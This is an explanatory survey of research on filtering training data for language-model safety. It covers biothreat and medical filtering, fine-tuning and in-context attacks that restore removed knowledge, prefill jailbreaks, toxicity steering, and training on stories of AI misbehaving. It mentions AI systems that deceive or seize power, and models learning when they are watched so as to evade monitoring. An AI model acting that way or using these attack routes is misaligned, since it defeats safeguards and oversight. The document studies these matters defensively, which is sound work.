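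Mohri and colleagues mainly report prediction loss, and the work on classifiers shows that loss and test scores can move in opposite directions. Neither measure shows whether a model is honest, refuses dangerous requests or treats its users well. The models had no fine-tuning or preference training, so the experiments don't show how an assistant built on unfiltered text would behave. The experiments also used only dense networks, which use all their weights for every token, while many newer models use only some of theirs.

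A large model's ability to keep bad text separate from good text may be less desirable by these other standards. A model that recognises a page of conspiracy theories and predicts it well has learned to write one, and may do so when a prompt resembles the start of such a page. The models that behaved well in conversation but badly when the answer had to look like Python had learned a similar separation. Average loss would hardly reveal the problem, because it falls when a model gets better at predicting conspiracy theories.

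The pool dates from before 2023 and contains little AI-written text, and Mohri and colleagues do not know whether the growing amount of it on the web will be harmful. Small random samples also contain fewer duplicates than the whole web. The researchers compared only two options, keeping a page at full weight or discarding it, so a developer with enough compute to train on everything might still do better by showing the model good pages more often. Developers who filter out toxic or hazardous text are not doing it to lower prediction loss, so a lower loss without the filter is not a reason for them to stop.

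## Removing hazardous and toxic text before training

Developers may want to discard some accurate, well-written text as well as the badly written pages that quality filters remove. A paper explaining how a virus became more infectious could help someone build a biological weapon, even though learning from it lowers a model's prediction loss. In such cases, the designers want the model to know less than it could learn from the data. Experiments since 2025 show that filtering can reduce a model's specialised scientific knowledge in this way. It is less clear whether developers should filter out toxic language, because training on more of it has sometimes made a model easier to correct afterwards.

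### A filter for text on biological threats

The problem is most serious for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The developer can't recall the copies, and users can fine-tune a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model is safer if it never learns the dangerous material. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats.

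Their filter had two stages. Llama 3.3 70B listed key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and a simple search let through every training document with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 per cent of them. The researchers then used a classifier to select which of the remaining documents to discard. The filter added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training. In a stricter version, they skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more of the terms.

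The researchers tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on specialised biology. The questions are harmless but close to what a weapon-maker would need to know. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent, so the researchers used two harder versions. The first leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the second, the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. Guessing scores 25 per cent on both.

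| Filter | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 36% | 45% | 56% |
| Search and classifier | 35% | 26% | 44% | 57% |
| Search alone | 35% | 24% | 43% | 56% |

Filtering removed almost all of the models' advantage over guessing when they rated each answer separately, and about 40 per cent of it when they were shown all the options together. Some of the remaining advantage may come from skill at multiple-choice tests. The models' general ability hardly changed.

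*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment at Anthropic. Removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 per cent relative to chance and preserved useful capabilities. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI also filtered hazardous biosecurity text from the training data of an open-weight model. But Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies reveal very little about such filtering.

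### Fine-tuning the knowledge back in

A filtered model can still learn the missing material later. To simulate an attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the documents that had supplied the key terms. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens, whereas attackers had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps.

The main alternative they tested was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it processes harmful text. Before any tampering, it worked about as well as filtering. But fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid it, even though that text taught the model nothing about biological threats. The same training did not change the filtered models' scores. This is probably because circuit breaking leaves most of the knowledge in the weights, where a little further training can make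 it usable again, while a filtered model has to learn it from scratch.

Ten thousand steps is still not much protection. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone able to run it could run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to obtain than computing time, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, but they did not measure how much data an attacker would need.

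The same limit applies to models of biology. The developers of Evo 2 trained it on genomes but left out those of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded genomes can improve some of its dangerous capabilities. Nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have done, so it is unclear how much of the filter's effect fine-tuning reverses.

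An attacker may be able to get around filtering without changing the weights, by putting the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the help of a particular scientific abstract. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. A model that can search the web could therefore find and use the information its developer removed. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Someone who can find the right abstract may gain little from the model anyway. A company that keeps its weights private can also use this limitation to its advantage, by giving trusted users a database of sensitive material and withholding it from everyone else.

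The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology in place of the missing facts. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised scores on the exam on hazardous knowledge. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit patterns in the questions.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

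Filtering whole documents is imprecise. If a farming article contains two sentences on a disease, the developer must either discard the article or keep the sentences. Even short passages can affect what a model learns, since GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and biology as the related subject they wanted to preserve.

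Labelling every token by hand would be impossible, so they started with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that OpenAI used to find the toxic persona feature. They picked 600 features related to medicine and marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then added neighbouring tokens that activated any of the 600, so the label would cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. They used these labels to train a small classifier that reads the text on both sides of a token, because only context shows whether a "virus" has infected a patient or a computer.

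The experiments tested two ways of filtering the tokens the classifier marked. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. Removal also hides the tokens from the model by replacing them with a placeholder.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and calculated a compute slowdown for each filtered model, which is the computing used to train it divided by the computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal. It grew with scale for both kinds of filtering, because larger unfiltered models keep getting better at medicine while filtered ones have little medical text to learn from.

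The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. The filtered models did slightly worse in biology but no worse in other subjects. Rathi and Radford also varied how strict the filters were, removing between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens. For the same loss on medical papers, token filtering consistently gave a lower loss on biology papers than document filtering.

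An attacker could restore the medical knowledge with less than 7,000 times as much compute. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, a leading method of unlearning. Unlearning trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge, and RMU does this by disrupting the model's internal representation of the unwanted subject. Bringing the 1.8-billion-parameter model back to the level of an unfiltered one took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens after token removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. In larger models, the fine-tuning needed was a smaller share of the original training, though this share fell more slowly for filtering than for RMU.

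### Bad labels and an aggressive filter

The best classifier still disagreed with its reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens. Rathi and Radford flipped some of its labels at random to see how much such errors matter. If a classifier is right with probability a, and a share r of its labels are flipped, its error rate becomes

1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

Flipping 5 per cent of the labels raises the error rate from 11 to about 15 per cent. Small increases like this made the filter much less effective, but further errors made less difference once the error rate was high.

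A developer who can't improve the classifier can lower its threshold so that it removes any token with even a small chance of being medical. This also removes a lot of harmless text, but a larger training run can make up for that loss.

Suppose a developer wants to filter medical text out of a collection with 1 billion medical tokens and 99 billion others. A cautious filter that removes 90 per cent of the medical tokens and 5 per cent of the others leaves 100 million medical tokens and 94 billion others. An aggressive filter that removes 99.9 per cent of the medical tokens and 60 per cent of the others leaves 1 million and about 40 billion. If the developer applies the aggressive filter to a collection 2.5 times as large, 2.5 million medical tokens remain, along with 99 billion others, as many as in the original collection. These figures are invented, but they show how a larger collection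 can restore ordinary knowledge without restoring much of the unwanted kind. Larger models also learn more from each remaining harmless token.

In experiments on models of up to 521 million parameters, stricter filtering moved the models, given enough scale, closer to the best available trade-off between ignorance of medicine and knowledge of everything else. At any given size, though, it also made them worse at non-medical subjects.

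Filtering might work less well for the largest models. Their developers are already short of good text, and an aggressive filter would worsen the shortage. Rathi and Radford also warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. This is plausible, because models have learned backdoors from only 250 planted documents.

### Using unwanted text to suppress knowledge

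Developers can also use the text they filter out to help keep its knowledge out of a model. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models on the text that remained after filtering and interleaved steps that deliberately made them worse at predicting medical text. For a model with 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as many medical tokens to match an unfiltered model as with filtering alone. The suppression also raises loss on the text that the developer wants to keep, but this trade-off became more favourable as models grew.

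*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) instead confines unwanted knowledge to a set of weights that the developer can later delete. During training, examples labelled as unwanted change only those weights. Unlabelled examples of the same subject then tended to change those weights too, so labelling mistakes did less harm. In a model trained on Wikipedia, the method removed knowledge of biology with less loss of other knowledge than filtering caused, whether the filter discarded only biology articles or also those on medicine, chemistry and earth science.

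Both results support learning from the unwanted data in a controlled way rather than discarding it. They also help explain why unlearning after training performs so poorly, since both methods act during training, when the model would otherwise acquire the knowledge.

### Dangerous answers from safe facts

Even a perfect filter would fail if a model could work out the removed knowledge from the text that remained. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small models trained on facts about imaginary drugs. It treated the statement that a drug causes heart failure as a legitimate warning about a side effect, but counted an answer telling someone which drug to use to cause heart failure as harmful.

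The researchers removed every harmful example from the training data but kept the warnings. Their model learned to refuse direct requests for harm, but an attacker who wrote the first word of its reply still got a harmful answer 30.6 per cent of the time. After further fine-tuning on harmless data, this rose to 43.2 per cent. When they removed the warnings as well, both rates fell almost to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions dropped from 73.5 to 53.9 per cent.

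Labelling the text worked better. The researchers kept the warnings, as in the first filter, and added a short label after each passage marking it safe or unsafe. The two attacks then succeeded 7.6 and 2.2 per cent of the time, and accuracy on harmless questions was 75.0 per cent. In this imaginary world, the harmful answer is the warning read backwards, so the result may overstate how easily a model could reconstruct a difficult laboratory procedure. But the method also made a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on real web text more resistant to attacks.

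### Toxic text that made toxicity easier to remove

Developers commonly filter insults and hate speech out of training data so that a model will produce less of them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, added such text instead. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language. The posts made up between 0 and 25 per cent of the total, depending on the version.

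They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity. Steering worked best. As the model writes, steering shifts its internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on the ToxiGen test, with the loss on ordinary text in brackets. Lower is better for both.

| Correction after pretraining | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
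| None | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 (2.62) | 29.1 (2.62) |
| Preference training | 38.9 (2.71) | 27.5 (2.73) |
| Weak steering | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
| Strong steering | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |

Without correction, the 4chan posts made the model more toxic. With any of the corrections, the 4chan model was less toxic than the model trained on clean text. Weak steering of the 4chan model gave a better toxicity score than strong steering of the clean one, and did far less damage to ordinary predictions. Adding 4chan text beyond 10 per cent made steering less effective again.

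Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. It represents each one as a direction in its internal activity, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. They measure the entanglement of a concept as its largest overlap with any other, using the absolute cosine of the angle between the two directions. If toxicity overlaps with another concept by 0.8, moving the model one unit away from toxicity also shifts the other concept by 0.8. With N concepts in M dimensions, the largest overlap can't be smaller than

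√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)).

If a network represents 12 concepts as directions in four dimensions, at least two of those directions must overlap, with an absolute cosine similarity of 0.43 or more. In a tiny network of this size, researchers found that a rare concept overlapped with others more than the rest did, and that its overlap shrank as they added examples of it. A model that has read very little toxic text may similarly represent toxicity in a direction that overlaps with unrelated concepts, so steering the model away from toxicity damages those concepts too.

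Evidence from the larger model is consistent with this but less direct. When a quarter of its training text came from 4chan, simple classifiers detected toxicity from its internal activity about one percentage point more accurately on average. The improvement was concentrated in a few attention heads, the components that combine information from different words. This matters because steering acts only on the 30 heads where these classifiers are most accurate.

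The advantage was smaller on a second test, Real Toxicity Prompts, where the two models had nearly the same trade-off. Strong steering reduced the clean model's toxicity to 13.3 with a loss of 2.88, and medium steering reduced the 4chan model's to 14.3 with a loss of 2.85. The experiments used only one small model and two training runs per mixture, so the best share of toxic text could be quite different in a large model. A developer who releases the weights also can't make users apply the steering, and without it the 4chan model is more toxic than the clean one.

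Removing toxic text seems to improve a model that gets no later correction. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a study of very small models, 3.39 per cent of the training sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing them significantly reduced the models' bias and slightly harmed their performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance equally but reduced bias less, so the smaller dataset alone does not explain the drop in bias.

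However, filters can introduce a different bias. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters described in them. The filters reduced harmful content but left groups vulnerable to discrimination even more underrepresented in the data, perhaps because they also discard harmless text that mentions these groups.

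### Text about misbehaving AI

The web also contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model asked to act as an AI assistant might treat that writing as a description of how to behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI. For one version, a list of blocked terms removed most of this text, which cut the pretraining data by 9.3 per cent. For two other versions, about 1 per cent of the training text was invented articles and stories in which an AI faced a serious choice, behaving badly in one version and well in the other.

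The models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. The researchers had based their invented documents on some of these scenarios and kept the rest separate. The table gives the share of bad choices before any fine-tuning.

| Training text | Scenarios used for the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
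| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples to the unfiltered text helped much more. The stories about bad AI had only a small effect, and none on the separate scenarios. The good examples still made a difference after fine-tuning and preference training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model chose badly 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The average score on seven ability tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

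After the same later training, the model trained on extra stories about bad AI made fewer bad choices than the one trained on unfiltered data. Tice and colleagues suggest that it had learned to represent misbehaviour more clearly, which made the misbehaviour easier to train away. This would be the same effect as in the 4chan experiment. But each version was trained only once, and the test was a choice between two written options, which is much simpler than acting well during a long task.

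A later experiment with more realistic tests found little lasting benefit. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, used about 340 million tokens of these documents to train models similar in size to o4-mini. OpenAI added the documents between pretraining and the training that teaches a model to reason, and left out safety training so that it would not obscure the result. On the kind of question used in the earlier study, the models differed in the expected direction, but by less. In tests based on conversations and work as an agent, the model trained on good examples was not consistently better than the one trained on bad examples.

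In the conversation tests, both models did as well as or better than a model trained on neither set. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on bad examples did best. OpenAI suggests that both sets may simply have drawn the models' attention to alignment, but says it has no good explanation. The experiment does not rule out a benefit from adding such text throughout pretraining, as Tice and colleagues did, or from other kinds of text.

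### Knowledge to withhold and behaviour to recognise

O'Brien and colleagues propose a distinction between precise knowledge and behaviour that would reconcile many of these results. Precise knowledge, such as a laboratory technique, comes from a small number of documents, so a model that never reads them can't supply it. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request needs no special knowledge, so a model can pick up such behaviour from ordinary text, and may need to recognise it to avoid it. They found that models another group had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than unfiltered ones.

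Rathi and Radford found further support when they trained their models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. Despite its lack of medical knowledge, the model trained with token removal refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary ones. The unfamiliar words were enough to identify a medical question. This would not work for toxic sentences, which mostly use familiar words. The filtered models also had difficulty with the finer distinction between neurology and infectious disease. The model trained with document filtering did badly even at the simpler task, refusing ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

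The distinction is not clean. The imaginary drugs show that a model can sometimes derive harmful knowledge from facts worth keeping. Removing text about AI also reduced bad choices, even though those are a matter of behaviour. Writing about AI can contain both kinds of material. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers add examples of AI behaving well but consider removing detailed discussions of how people monitor a model's reasoning, because a model could use them to work out when somebody is watching.
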